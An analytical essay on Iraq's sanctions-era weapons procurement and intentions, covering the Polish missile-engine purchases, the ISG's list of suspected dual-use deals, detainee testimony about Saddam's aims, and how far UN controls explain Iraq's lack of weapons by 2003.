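According to *MIC Front Companies*, a section of the Duelfer report, such purchases normally began when a factory issued a tender. Any contractor that MIC security had approved could bid to supply ordinary items, but for specialised ones the MIC invited particular suppliers through their agents in Iraq or Jordan. A seven-member committee chose among the bids by price and by how much it favoured each supplier. The factory then passed the contract to one of the MIC's trading companies, which dealt with the supplier.

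Al-Basha'ir, the largest trading company, was founded in 1991. Many of its staff were intelligence officers, and it also traded in food, building materials and generators as cover. It kept two sets of papers for each sensitive purchase. One set listed the real goods, and the other described them as something harmless, such as air conditioning systems in place of spare parts for tanks. The true set went to one of Saddam's security services or, in some cases, a company official took it home.

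The Al-Karamah State Establishment, Iraq's main missile developer, ordered the Volga engines through ARMOS, a trading company that the MIC had set up with a Russian general in 1998. The foreign intermediary was Ewex, a front company in Poland with support from Iraqi intelligence. One of its founders was an Iraqi doctoral student. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Ewex used scrap dealers to collect engines and other parts of decommissioned missiles from yards run by the Polish military property agency. Iraq signed four contracts for engines between January 2001 and August 2002. An official from the MIC, an intelligence officer and the head of Al-Karamah met to work out how to hide the deal from the UN.

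Iraq often also needed a false end-user certificate. Exporting countries commonly ask for this document, which names the final user of the goods, before they license a sale. The Syrian defence ministry supplied certificates for some deals. The ISG does not mention one in its account of the Polish deal, and scrap may have attracted less attention than new missile parts. According to Iraqi documents, an Iraqi delegation held talks in early 2003 with Rosoboronexport, Russia's state arms exporter. Its executives reportedly insisted on shipping through a third country with false certificates, because a government agency could not be seen to supply Iraq. On the way home, the delegation stopped in Damascus to collect certificates for anti-tank and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. The Russian government denied supplying Iraq with weapons.

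A false certificate can work because the exporting country usually has no one in the receiving country to check it. UNMOVIC concluded that export licensing based only on these certificates, without on-site inspection, could not solve the problem of goods being re-exported to Iraq from a third country.

Most of the engines travelled through Syria. In April 2002 Ewex asked for more time to deliver because the goods had to take a roundabout route to avoid UN inspectors and foreign intelligence services. Three shipments of engines and spare parts followed that year. The third, with 32 engines and 750 related items, arrived at the Syrian port of Tartus, and Al-Karamah took it on to Baghdad. The MIC also arranged a route through Jordan in case someone intercepted the cargoes bound for Syria. SES International, a Syrian company, handled the transport of goods from Belarus to Iraq under the protection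 of Syrian intelligence and charged 10 per cent of the contract price.

The payment papers are detailed enough to check against one another. Iraq paid $1,263,360 for 96 engines, or $13,160 each. A memorandum authorises $200,690 as a quarter of the price of 61 engines that had reached Syrian ports, again $13,160 each. A third document mentions $500,080 for engines delivered in June 2001. The ISG describes their number as unspecified, but at the same price the sum buys exactly 38, the size of an earlier contract mentioned elsewhere in the papers. The money went through accounts at a Jordanian bank. Many engines arrived damaged, and Iraqi officials wrote to each other about late penalties and compensation before the MIC paid Ewex in full.

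The Duelfer report estimates that about 280 of the engines came from Poland, though the ISG acknowledged some confusion about the exact number, and one senior official remembered only about 200. The report's *Regime Strategic Intent* chapter gives a total of at least 380 from all suppliers, which it lists as Poland and "possibly Russia or Belarus". UNMOVIC also counted at least 380. If both estimates are right, roughly 100 engines came from outside Poland, and the ISG was not sure where.

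At the Polish price, 380 engines would have cost about $5 million, less than a two-thousandth of the ISG's estimate of Iraq's illicit income. Iraq could have afforded them even in its poorest years under sanctions. Stopping the purchase would therefore have meant intercepting the engines in a Polish scrapyard or a Syrian port. Polish police arrested Ewex officials in 2003 and found contracts with Al-Basha'ir, shipping documents and payment orders, but by then Iraq had had most of its engines for some time.

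### Why the controls did worst with missiles

Resolution 687 let Iraq design, test and build missiles with ranges of up to 150 kilometres, but allowed no such work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Regime Strategic Intent* judges that this allowance let Iraq keep its missile engineers employed and its factories largely intact, which put it in a position to exceed the limit later. Between 1991 and 1998 Iraq declared its work on liquid- and solid-fuelled missiles and on unmanned aircraft.

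Selling Iraq parts for the shorter-range missiles was still illegal, because the arms embargo covered all weapons and components. In the early years the embargo stopped some of this trade. UNMOVIC describes a foreigner under contract to several Iraqi missile establishments who visited three countries between 1993 and 1995 in search of guidance parts. He opened an office and several bank accounts in one of them and shipped parts out through a chain of private companies. Inspectors were in Iraq asking questions when another country intercepted a shipment on its way there, and Iraq then handed over to them the parts it had already received.

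After Saddam gave an instruction in 1997 to improve Iraq's missiles, the MIC and Iraqi intelligence began working together on missile purchases. This work sped up after the inspectors left in December 1998, and the government authorised designs with ranges beyond the limit. Iraq began the Al Samud II programme in 2001 and had supplied the missile to its forces by 2002, along with the solid-fuelled Al Fat'h missile. Russian engineers reviewed designs for the Al Samud II and helped develop it. Guidance and control systems came from suppliers in countries including Belarus, Russia and Yugoslavia.

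The ISG also found plans or designs for much larger missiles, including three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres and a cruise missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres. None reached production, and only one reportedly got past the design stage. A missile of this kind might have used several Volga engines firing together, and Iraq built a new test stand that could have handled such a cluster with some modification. Iraq also built or refurbished equipment for making large solid-fuel motors. An Indian engineering company designed and built a plant to make ammonium perchlorate, which accounts for more than half the weight of modern solid propellant.

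The ISG thought that 380 engines were more than the Al Samud II immediately needed and could have been meant for these larger missiles. This is possible, but the surplus is weak evidence by itself. Many of the engines arrived damaged, and UNMOVIC notes that Iraq had responded to new export controls in the 1980s by over-ordering in case it couldn't get supplies later. The designs are much better evidence of what Iraq wanted, because a country that intended to keep its missiles' range below 150 kilometres would not design one with a range of 1,000.

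Iraq also tried and failed to buy complete longer-range missiles. In 1999 a North Korean company corresponded with Iraqi intelligence about technology for missiles with a range of 1,300 kilometres. An Iraqi defence ministry memo records talks in October 2000 that covered a missile with a range of 1,500 kilometres, though one of Iraq's main negotiators firmly denied that they had discussed one. By mid-2001 Iraq had signed military contracts worth $10 million with North Korean companies. After a visit in September 2001 it agreed four more, for parts that the ISG thought were meant for the Al Samud II, but North Korea then backed away and said it would study the matter. There is no evidence that North Korea delivered any longer-range missiles. The ISG also found no sign that Iraq had kept Scud-type missiles from before 1991.

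The inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In December Iraq gave them a declaration that described the Al Samud II, the Al Fat'h and its new missile facilities. In February 2003 the UN convened a panel of experts to examine both missiles, and based on the panel's findings it banned the Al Samud II and ordered its destruction. Destruction began in early March and was still unfinished when the inspectors left later that month.

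Missiles were the one area in which Iraq had a prohibited weapon in production when the war came. The import controls missed hundreds of engines, whose purchase broke the embargo whatever the missile's range. Inspection worked much better. The UN ruled against the missile about three months after inspectors returned, although Iraq's own declaration helped and Iraq was under threat of invasion. The range limit made the inspectors' job harder than a complete ban would have. A 140-kilometre missile requires the same skills, engines and test stands as a 200-kilometre one, so inspectors could not tell from the programme's existence that Iraq was cheating and had to measure what the missile could do.

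### Suspected dual-use purchases

Most of Iraq's illicit suppliers sold conventional arms. The Iraq Survey Group names 14 countries whose companies helped Iraq buy these arms, and several governments that directly supported or endorsed the trade. It also names six countries, several of them among the 14, but says only that their companies "seem to have engaged in possible WMD-related trade".

*Suspected WMD-Related Dual-Use Goods and Procurement Transactions*, Annex I of the Iraq Survey Group's chapter on finance and procurement, lists the suspected chemical, biological and nuclear purchases. Apart from the Danish entry that the ISG withdrew in 2005, there are 16 cases. Sorted by how far each deal went, they look rather less alarming than the annex's title:

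| Stage reached | Goods |
|---|---|
| Request for bids, quotation, offer or negotiation (10 cases) | 20 mobile laboratory trucks; autoclaves for sterilising equipment (two cases); laboratory equipment for genetic work; a DNA synthesiser; 10 freeze dryers; machinery for filling injections with dry powder; a detergent plant with spray dryers; 10 tonnes of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin; a hormone tablet factory |
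| Contract signed, nothing received (1 case) | Production lines for magnets |
| Purchase or delivery reported, at least in part (4 cases) | A $5,000 kit of laboratory reagents; laboratory equipment and chemical precursors from India; atropine injectors; machinery from a contract for magnet materials |
| No particular transaction given (1 case) | Industrial equipment from a French company |

The headings in the annex sometimes overstate the entries below them. One refers to "Chemical Warfare Raw Materials" from the French company, but the entry describes only high-tech industrial equipment, some of which had weapons uses. Another refers to the "transfer" of technology for making hormone tablets, but the entry records only an offer, made in late January 2003.

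Of the four cases in which goods reportedly changed hands, the Indian one is the most serious. The annex says that Iraq used an Indian company and a jointly owned front company to buy laboratory equipment and precursors, and that the goods crossed the Syrian and Jordanian borders under false cargo manifests, with bribes paid to prevent customs inspections. It does not name the chemicals or give quantities, and the ISG found no bulk purchases of precursors anywhere. A Turkish company supplied the atropine injectors, starting in August 2002. Atropine is an antidote to nerve agents, so an army might want it because it plans to use them or because it fears that somebody else will, and we cannot tell which from the purchase alone.

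The magnets are in the annex because of their possible nuclear uses. A Romanian company agreed to supply production lines that could make one ton of magnets a year, along with raw materials and training for two years, but Iraq received no equipment or materials. Iraq did receive a press and a mixer under a contract with a Belarusian company for ferrite magnets and related materials.

The ISG cautioned that, for the whole list, it "cannot determine whether UN sanctions were actually breached", because it lacked full technical specifications for the goods and did not know whether the UN had approved the exports. Investigating such breaches was also outside its scope. The dual-use lists set exact technical thresholds, so a freeze dryer might need a notification only above a certain size. An autoclave for a hospital could be lawful if the UN had consented. The annex is best read as a list of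 leads that someone would have had to check against the UN's own files.

Buying goods outside the UN's procedures was also weak evidence that Iraq wanted them for weapons. Between 1996 and 1998, UNSCOM's inspectors found dual-use goods that had reached Iraqi sites without notification. Iraq said it had bought them on the "local market", from private Iraqi traders who imported them. According to UNMOVIC, this practice eventually became common throughout Iraq's trading economy and was dominant after 1998. From 1999 to 2002, Iraq imported various dual-use chemical and biological goods, some of them outside the UN's procedures, and later declared most of those to UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC found no evidence that any of the imports had been used for chemical or biological weapons. Civilian buyers had reason to avoid a slow approval process, and middlemen could profit from helping them.

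### From contract to delivery to use

A signed contract shows that Iraq wanted goods and found someone who promised to supply them, but not that the goods arrived. Suppliers knew that Iraq could hardly sue them if they failed to deliver. The introduction to *Regime Finance and Procurement*, the chapter that includes Annex I, warns that Iraqi documents and detainees often "stop short of confirming that a particular transaction was consummated". In January 2003, for instance, Al-Basha'ir complained to the head of the MIC that the goods from four Russian contracts signed in December 2001 had still not fully arrived.

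Proof that goods were delivered does not show how Iraq used them. The Duelfer report documents the purchase of the Polish engines as well as any other, with contracts, prices, ports and bank accounts, yet the ISG found no evidence that Iraq had ever fitted them to active missiles. UNMOVIC, writing about Iraq's missile imports more generally, says that Iraq used some of the items to produce the Al Samud II. Both statements can be true, but only someone who had inspected the missiles and matched the parts could have determined whether the Polish engines were among those items. Use is even harder to establish from records for dual-use equipment, because the invoice would be identical whatever the buyer did with the machine.

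The absence of a purchase from the records is harder to interpret. Al-Basha'ir kept double books, so a search for suspicious goods by name could miss them, and the ISG's linguists had not got through most of the captured pages. A reagent kit or a DNA synthesiser could easily have escaped notice. A bulk order for precursors would also have left records with banks and a supplier abroad, which Iraq could not have destroyed, so the ISG's failure to find one is much stronger evidence that no such order was placed.

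## What interviews and captured records showed about Iraq's intentions

To assess what Saddam meant to do once sanctions ended, the ISG relied mainly on what he and his officials said, because contracts and invoices seldom showed more than what Iraq had tried to buy. It compared their statements with captured papers and tapes where possible.

*Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that from 1991 to 2003 Saddam's first aim, apart from staying in power, was to end sanctions. It also concludes that he wanted to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions had gone and the economy had recovered, though with a different mix of weapons from before. He intended to concentrate on ballistic missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, and he hoped to have a nuclear weapon eventually. Iran was his main reason, ahead of balancing Israel and gaining status among Arab states.

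On this account, Saddam had good reason to hold off on banned programmes, because the discovery of one would have wrecked his campaign against sanctions. The key findings are less clear about nuclear weapons. They state both that he meant to develop a nuclear capability step by step, regardless of international pressure and economic risk, and that starting any banned programme would have been too risky. Iraq made no concerted nuclear effort after 1991, which fits the second statement better.

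The ISG found no written plan for reviving the weapons, and no group of planners apart from Saddam. It judged that his lieutenants knew his goal from their long association with him and his occasional firm remarks. *Regime Strategic Intent* calls the evidence that he was preserving a capability "fragmentary and circumstantial", but in the next sentence claims "clear evidence" that he intended to resume the weapons programmes, a claim whose strength depends on the witnesses.

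### The witnesses

The agent who questioned Saddam knew what the Iraq Survey Group wanted to learn and regularly joined its analysts' discussions, but had nothing to offer Saddam in return for answers. In his covering message to the group's report, Duelfer writes that Saddam's only motive for talking was to shape how history would remember him. Duelfer expected Saddam to keep defending his record and very likely to contradict his earlier statements.

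The ISG also gave some detainees written "homework". Three answered questions this way several times: Abd Hamid Mahmud, the presidential secretary; Tariq Aziz, a deputy prime minister and for years Saddam's main adviser on foreign affairs; and Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who ran the MIC from 1997. Many of the answers were long and detailed.

Analysts checked these accounts against documents and other witnesses where they could. Taha Yasin Ramadan, a vice president, gave them details of corruption in Oil-for-Food when they showed him a captured document about his role in allocating oil contracts. Technical and purchasing papers helped them verify what Huwaysh told them. These checks worked well for money and equipment, but contracts could not confirm what Saddam had said to his secretary in private.

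Many detainees avoided sensitive subjects in similar ways, according to *Regime Strategic Intent*. They blamed people who were dead or had fled, or offered information the ISG already had. Ali Hasan al-Majid, a presidential adviser known as Chemical Ali, talked colourfully and at length but denied any part in the chemical attacks on the Kurds. Sabir al-Duri, a former general, by contrast linked himself to assassinations abroad and the torture of political prisoners.

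These men feared prosecution, so they had a strong reason to deny that they had worked on banned weapons. They had much less reason to deny that Saddam wanted such weapons, since his wishes did not incriminate them and discussing them could make a prisoner look helpful. Their accounts may well therefore overstate his intentions.

### Past use and the fear of Iran

The ISG's case starts from Saddam's belief that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's larger army from overrunning his own in the 1980s, and that missile attacks on Tehran in 1988 had helped force Iran to accept a ceasefire. He also believed that his chemical and biological weapons had deterred the coalition from going on to Baghdad in 1991.

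Saddam's government often recorded its high-level meetings, which gave the ISG evidence that no detainee could have slanted. One tape it recovered probably dates from the second week of January 1991, shortly before the coalition attacked. On it, Saddam orders that chemical and "germ" weapons be ready for use and names Riyadh, Jeddah and all Israel's cities as targets. Husayn Kamil replies that crews at the air bases already have chemical warheads and know how to arm them.

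Two months later the government used chemical weapons against the Shia revolt in southern Iraq, while coalition troops were still in the country. Husayn Kamil asked for the nerve agent VX, but none was available. He chose sarin over mustard gas because mustard gas lingers and the coalition might have detected it. Helicopters dropped between 10 and 20 sarin bombs, by one participant's estimate. The bombs were designed for fast aircraft flying much higher and probably didn't work properly, so the crews switched to tear gas. The ISG said in its key findings that chemical weapons helped crush the revolt. The episode is weak evidence that they were militarily useful, but it shows how readily Saddam's government used them.

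This evidence shows that Saddam valued the weapons highly up to the spring of 1991. That summer he ordered his undeclared stocks destroyed because the disadvantages of keeping them had become too great. It is plausible that he would want the weapons again, but the evidence doesn't show how much he would have given up to get them ten years later.

Evidence other than the detainees' statements also supports the Iranian motive. Most of Iraq's ground forces faced the Iranian border throughout the sanctions years. Captured documents show that Iraq's National Security Committee advised in October 2001 that Iran would remain the country's main enemy. Earlier that year, Iran had fired more than 60 missiles at a base in Iraq belonging to the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an armed Iranian opposition group. Iraqi commanders thought that without chemical weapons, their border forces could survive the first two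 waves of an invasion but would then be overrun.

Between 1998 and 2003 Iraq's leaders saw Iran as a long-term danger but rated the immediate risk as low. One senior official thought Saddam exaggerated the threat. Saddam may also have had a reason to stress Iran to an American questioner, who was likely to find the Iranian threat a more sympathetic motive than hostility to Israel. The presidential secretary remembered him mentioning both countries.

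### Keeping the scientists

The main evidence of Iraq's intentions from its actions is that it kept its weapons scientists in state jobs and inside the country. Ja'far Diya' Ja'far, who had led the nuclear weapons programme, said Saddam himself set this policy in meetings with officials in 1991 and 1992. According to the presidential secretary, Saddam told the scientists to "preserve plans in their minds". Aziz said Saddam preferred to keep the knowledge in people's heads because inspectors might find documents.

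Spending on scientists rose once Iraq had money again. According to Huwaysh, Saddam met his senior nuclear scientists in 1999 and offered them whatever they needed. Salaries at the atomic energy commission increased tenfold between 2001 and 2003. The MIC sponsored about 40 university research projects in 1997 and 3,200 in 2002.

These measures would have made it easier to restart a weapons programme, but Iraq had other reasons for them. Saddam had admired science since the early 1970s, when he oversaw the atomic energy commission as vice president, and he had built up the universities. A secretive government might also keep weapons scientists at home for fear of what they would tell foreign intelligence services. Saddam often ordered the MIC to develop military inventions that scientists had pitched to him, and none of these projects involved chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

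Ja'far thought that Saddam would have revived all the programmes after sanctions, but said that retaining scientists was the only step Iraq had taken to prepare for this. Huwaysh remembered no discussion among the leadership about preserving weapons expertise, though he saw clear efforts to maintain nuclear knowledge and skills. The evidence that Iraq was preserving expertise is therefore strongest for nuclear weapons, which would have taken Iraq the longest to build.

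### What Saddam told his aides

The most direct testimony comes from Abd Hamid Mahmud, who worked beside Saddam from 1991 to 2003. He wrote in detention that Saddam had said Iraq would resume production after sanctions to restore a balance with its neighbours. He also recalled Saddam saying that nobody would attack Iraq or any other Arab country if Iraq had a nuclear weapon. But Saddam often made such remarks in private, and other senior men heard nothing so definite. Aziz said that Saddam never formally stated an intention to resume, and Ja'far never heard him say it explicitly.

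Huwaysh recalled three conversations with Saddam. In 1999 Saddam asked how long it would take to build a production line for chemical agents. Huwaysh consulted experts and gave him an answer in line with the ISG's later estimates, but Saddam never raised it again. In 2001 Saddam asked whether Huwaysh had any programmes that he did not know about. Huwaysh took this as a test and said no. Early in 2002 Saddam ordered a missile with a range of 650 to 750 kilometres, to be ready within six months. When Huwaysh later reported that the design would reach only 550 kilometres and take three to five years, Saddam left the room and never mentioned it again.

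The question in 1999 shows that Saddam was still thinking about chemical weapons. It also suggests that he had no plan under way, because if he had, he would have had some use for the answer. The order for a missile is better evidence of intent, since it called for more than four times the permitted range while sanctions were still in force. But Saddam told his ministers that he did not regard ballistic missiles as weapons of mass destruction and hoped to negotiate the limit away, so his defiance on missiles is an uncertain guide to his intentions for other weapons.

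Huwaysh also had a personal interest in what he told the ISG. Several missile officials said that he had ordered work on designs with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres or more, one of them as early as 1998. He disputed all of their accounts.

Some testimony suggests that Saddam did not intend to restart the weapons programmes. Aziz said Saddam repeatedly told his ministers to take no part in weapons-related activity. Huwaysh wrote that Saddam had assured senior officials several times that Iraq did not want to return to its old programmes, provided that the Security Council kept its side of resolution 687. Saddam meant paragraph 14, which refers to a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and another minister remembered him making the same point to the cabinet in 2002. This condition would have required Israel to disarm, which was very unlikely to happen in Saddam's lifetime, so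 his renunciation came close to reserving the right to start again.

During the 1990s, senior Iraqis told Duelfer informally that Iraq might be inclined to give up its weapons programmes and ambitions if it had a security relationship with the United States. Washington never tested the offer. If the offer was sincere, Saddam's intentions depended on what other countries did as well as on his own ambitions. Saddam's debriefer asked him whether he would have rebuilt the weapons after sanctions, and Saddam only implied that Iraq would have done what was necessary.

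The nearest thing to a written decision is a secret resolution that two officials described to the ISG. They said that during the American and British bombing of December 1998, Saddam had the Revolutionary Command Council, Iraq's highest state body, cancel all of Iraq's undertakings to the UN since 1991. He signed three copies and told those present to keep the resolution secret until he announced it, which he never did. Both officials said they knew of no action that followed. The National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors, kept enforcing the UN's rules, and in 2002 it destroyed a mixer for missile propellant that the MIC had rebuilt in breach of them.

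### What his aides expected

Duelfer writes in the Iraq Survey Group report that virtually no senior Iraqi believed Saddam had given up banned weapons for good. Aziz thought Saddam would have started with the nuclear programme, and that Iraq could have had some weapons capability within two years of the end of sanctions. Huwaysh guessed that Iraq would have restored many of the banned programmes within five years. Ramadan thought Iraq could suspend the programmes only for a short time unless it found another counterweight to Iran.

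The many similar answers were not independent. The men who gave them had listened to the same speeches and served the same ruler for decades, and guessing his wishes was part of their job. Aziz said the committee that advised Saddam on foreign policy usually argued for whatever its members thought he wanted. Its chairman then guessed at Saddam's wishes again when he reported their discussion to him.

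Their guesses could also be out of date. By early 2003 Saddam had decided to stop withholding information from the inspectors, but MIC staff did not believe it. They remembered the earlier policy of deception and feared punishment if they misread him. According to Huwaysh, Ramadan had to speak to a mass meeting for three hours to persuade them.

In autumn 2002 the ministers did not even know whether Iraq had weapons. Saddam asked them what inspectors could discover "when we have nothing", but Huwaysh, who ran the country's arms industry, began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something, because he could not see why else President Bush would be so sure that Iraq had weapons. Huwaysh's forecast of a decision that Saddam had not yet taken deserves considerable caution, since he was unsure what Iraq already had.

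### A plan that nobody wrote down

Duelfer called the failure to find documents setting out a plan "not meaningful one way or the other". Saddam usually gave orders verbally and often let his officials' ideas reach him without ever ruling on them, so they acted on what they thought he wanted.

*Regime Strategic Intent* gives some support to this view. Saddam used only spoken instructions to set up the three-man committee that managed the armed forces. The ISG never found the government's policy files on security, and ashes in government offices suggested that officials had burned them. Even when copies had existed, the files were in poor order. Some offices lacked typewriters, and an order from the 1980s required officials to write top-secret instructions by hand so that typists would not see them.

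But the same chapter notes that Saddam did issue detailed written instructions on weapons work in the 1980s, when the programmes were running at full strength. It reports no indication that he gave any to Husayn Kamil or Huwaysh under sanctions. A large programme needs budgets, buildings and hundreds of people, and would be hard to run on hints. The lack of known written instructions is therefore evidence against an active programme, though it doesn't show whether Saddam privately wanted one.

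The ISG's claim also becomes very hard to refute if neither silence nor obedience can count against it. The MIC had its scientists sign pledges not to do banned research, and an employee who signed one in 1993 said the penalty for breaking it was death. The obvious reading is that the government was serious about the ban. The ISG suggested that the pledges also gave Iraq something to show the UN, and that they may have kept any secret work under tight control by stopping unauthorised research. This is possible, but it would make a strict ban as good a sign of a hidden programme as a loose one.

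Under Duelfer's own rule, the lack of an order proves nothing either way, so the claim that Saddam was waiting for sanctions to end so that he could rebuild rests entirely on the scientists and the testimony. That evidence is almost as consistent with Saddam wanting to keep the choice open without having made it. An end to sanctions with Saddam still in power would have shown which was true, but that never happened.

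Tapes of Revolutionary Command Council meetings that Saddam had chaired might provide more direct evidence. In March 2005 translators were still working through a large collection of them. Duelfer expected the tapes to reveal a great deal about how the government made decisions, but no major surprises about weapons.

### Why Iraq behaved as if it were hiding weapons

Saddam's government obstructed inspectors for years, even though there were few weapons left to find after the mid-1990s. Saddam told his debriefer that he had deliberately left it unclear whether Iraq still had weapons, to deter Iran. He compared the inspections to a blow on a warrior's wrist, which can disable a strong arm. By exposing Iraq's weakness, they would have strengthened Iran.

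Iraq's official position was that it had disarmed, so it created ambiguity by withholding proof rather than by claiming to have weapons. There is little sign that Saddam explained such a policy to his colleagues. Al-Majid said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy but wanted to avoid looking weak, and a former minister blamed Saddam's ego. Saddam's own explanation should be discounted somewhat, because a defeated ruler concerned with his place in history would probably rather be remembered for outwitting Iran than for being too proud to admit weakness.

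Saddam misled his own side about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He told his generals to do their jobs and leave the rest to him, because he had "something in his hand". In December 2002 he told them that Iraq had no such weapons, and according to Aziz their morale dropped rapidly.

Iraq's earlier lies were a separate obstacle. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), an article on the Iraqi leadership's choices between 1991 and 2003, describes how these lies left Iraq in a bind, because both further admissions and continued denial made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions.

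On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to making biological agents in bulk but denied putting them in weapons. In August Husayn Kamil fled to Jordan. Fearing what he would tell the UN, officials began burning the weapons documents they had been hiding, and destroyed about a quarter of them. Then they decided to blame him for the concealment, so they trucked the remaining boxes to his chicken farm overnight and led the inspectors there. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, which suggested that someone had thrown dirt on them to make them look as though they had been there for years. Iraq had given up a huge quantity of genuine records, but the main result was that UNSCOM trusted it less and began more aggressive inspections.

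After this, Iraq's leaders came to associate cooperation with closer scrutiny and longer sanctions. In July 1998 inspectors at air force headquarters found a document recording how many chemical munitions Iraq had used against Iran. It might have helped UNSCOM account for Iraq's chemical weapons, but officials took it back because they feared that Iran would use such records to claim compensation for its victims. A court jailed the brigadier who had failed to hide the document, and Saddam set up a committee to purge the MIC of records on its past programmes. The purge destroyed evidence that Iraq might have needed to prove that the weapons were gone.

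Braut-Hegghammer also finds that the leadership had pervasive principal-agent problems, meaning that it struggled to get subordinates to do what it wanted when it could not watch them. The Belfer Center's notice for her Harvard seminar, *Cheater's Dilemma*, states that Iraqi officials behaved as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. In a talk at Oxford, she used new primary sources to describe disagreements within the Iraqi state over what to disclose and what to deny.

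Her emphasis differs from the ISG's key findings, which treat Saddam's will and the government's policy as the same, but much of the ISG's own evidence supports her. Ramadan said that factory managers blocked inspectors in 2002 and 2003 because they thought Saddam still wanted it, although his policy had changed. The MIC hid its dual-use purchases from the National Monitoring Directorate, which it saw as an obstacle. Rihab Taha's team lied about where it had dumped anthrax, mainly because it feared the regime. If officials hid things for their own reasons, a locked door or papers in a scientist's house are not reliable evidence of Saddam's intentions.

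Some of the obstruction was meant to keep Saddam alive. He said he had used a telephone only twice since 1990 because he feared the Americans would locate and bomb him. In late 1998 he refused inspectors access to a Ba'th Party headquarters, and a former official said he did so to stop them from learning where he was. When inspectors arrived at one presidential site, Saddam left by the back gate. Before UN visits, the heads of the Special Security Organization, which protected him, told their staff to hide anything about his family and any papers on prisoners and human rights abuses.

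UNSCOM's search strategy made a clash with these guards almost inevitable. Its inspectors assumed that only Saddam could have ordered the concealment of weapons, so they focused on the agencies closest to him, which were also responsible for his safety. They had good reason, because the Special Security Organization had helped to hide banned weapons in 1991.

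## How far the controls explain the absence of weapons

By 2003 Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons beyond some old munitions, and no active programme to make more, although its obstruction made it look armed. Lopez and Cortright (2004), two American scholars of sanctions, argued in Foreign Affairs that the UN's controls were the reason. They may well be right, but the American-led coalition also bombed Iraq's factories in 1991, UN inspectors destroyed much of what was left, and Iraqi industry decayed.

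The controls could have denied Iraq the goods it needed or the money to buy them, or made a secret programme too likely to be discovered. The Security Council's promise to end sanctions could also have given Saddam a reason to stay disarmed. We can roughly test these explanations against the record. If lack of money was the obstacle, for instance, weapons work should have resumed once Iraq had money again.

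Iraq lost most of its weapons capability in 1991 and then went twelve years without rebuilding it. The loss and the failure to rebuild may have had different causes, so it helps to consider them separately.

### How Iraq lost its weapons

The bombing in the 1991 war explains much of what Iraq lacked that summer, but little of what it lacked in 2003. *Winning Without War* (Cortright, Lopez and Millar, 2002), a policy paper published five months before the invasion, credits American forces with destroying Iraq's main chemical weapons plants and a large share of its chemical munitions in 1991. But IAEA inspectors who arrived after the war still found an alarmingly extensive nuclear weapons programme, and the biological weapons factory at Al Hakam was still operating in the mid-1990s. Iraq could also rebuild what the bombs had destroyed, and it was putting up new chemical plants within five years.

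UN inspectors then supervised the destruction of much of what had survived. Cortright and colleagues list 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions, 690 tons of chemical agent, more than 3,000 tons of precursors, 426 pieces of chemical production equipment and 48 operational long-range missiles. These figures are more reliable than most others in the case because the inspectors counted the items themselves.

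Iraq secretly destroyed much of the rest in the summer of 1991 and, according to Braut-Hegghammer, disbanded its programmes soon afterwards. Chemical and nuclear disarmament therefore came before most of the controls existed. The Security Council ordered long-term monitoring of Iraqi industry only in October 1991, Iraq did not accept it until November 1993, and the inspectors installed their equipment in 1994. The import notification system dates from 1996. These later controls can help explain why Iraq didn't rearm, but not why it disarmed. The biological programme is an exception, because Iraq kept it going until 1995, when the inspectors were close to uncovering it.

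Iraq chose to destroy these weapons, but it did so under pressure. The trade embargo was already in force, and the ISG judged that Iraq gave up its long-range missiles to try to end sanctions quickly. Saddam also feared another attack. *The 2004 Roundtable on UN Sanctions against Iraq* (Wallensteen, Staibano and Eriksson, 2005) summarises a meeting at Uppsala University of scholars and practitioners with experience of the sanctions, who described a government shaken at home and anxious about any movement of American troops. Both motives favoured getting rid of the weapons, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

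### What changed after 1991

Conditions in Iraq changed enough over the following years to allow some comparisons:

| Period | Inspectors in Iraq | Illicit income, on ISG figures | Prohibited weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 to 1995 | Yes | About $430 million a year | Secret destruction in 1991; Al Hakam expanded under civilian cover; biological programme abandoned by late 1995 |
| 1996 to 1998 | Yes | About $270 million a year in 1996 and 1997 | No known chemical, biological or nuclear programme; Saddam orders better missiles in 1997 |
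| 1999 to late 2002 | No | More than $2 billion a year from 2000 | Missiles exceed the range limit; no known chemical, biological or nuclear programme |
| Late 2002 to March 2003 | Yes | More than $2 billion a year | Iraq starts destroying the Al Samud II missile on UN orders |

The most striking change is the growth of missile work after the inspectors left in December 1998. Their departure probably sped up the work, but the timing alone can't show by how much, because Iraq's income also rose sharply at about that time. In *Regime Strategic Intent*, the ISG names both the Oil-for-Food programme and the end of cooperation with inspectors as causes of the growth in missile work. It also dates the start of Iraq's wider military rebuilding to 1997, when inspectors were still in the country, and the peak to 2001.

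After 1998, Iraq's government could draw on the same income, smugglers and freedom from inspection for every type of weapon, yet only its missile programme exceeded UN limits. Any explanation based on money, smuggling or inspections alone has to account for this difference.

### Money

Estimates of how much money sanctions cost Iraq depend on a guess at how much oil it would otherwise have sold. In 2002, Cortright and colleagues put the government's loss at more than $150 billion. Two years later, Lopez and Cortright cited estimates as high as $250 billion. They thought that, with foreign investment, Iraq might have been pumping up to seven million barrels a day by the late 1990s, more than twice its peak before the Gulf War.

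Sanctions explain well why Iraq's conventional forces were so much weaker in 2003 than in 1990. Lopez and Cortright cite US State Department estimates that military spending fell from over $15 billion in 1989 to less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. Participants at Uppsala estimated that Iraq had imported about $6 billion of weapons a year before sanctions, roughly three times its yearly illicit income after 2000. Iraq could not have bought tanks and aircraft on that scale with its illicit income.

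The controls explain the absence of chemical and biological weapons much less well, because these are cheap by comparison. Iraq's illicit income grew roughly elevenfold between 1996 and 2001, yet no chemical, biological or nuclear programme restarted. Lopez and Cortright wrote that "almost no money was available" for such weapons. The ISG's findings on the MIC's budget, published a few months later, make this claim hard to defend, because by 2003 the MIC could surely have paid for a mustard gas production line.

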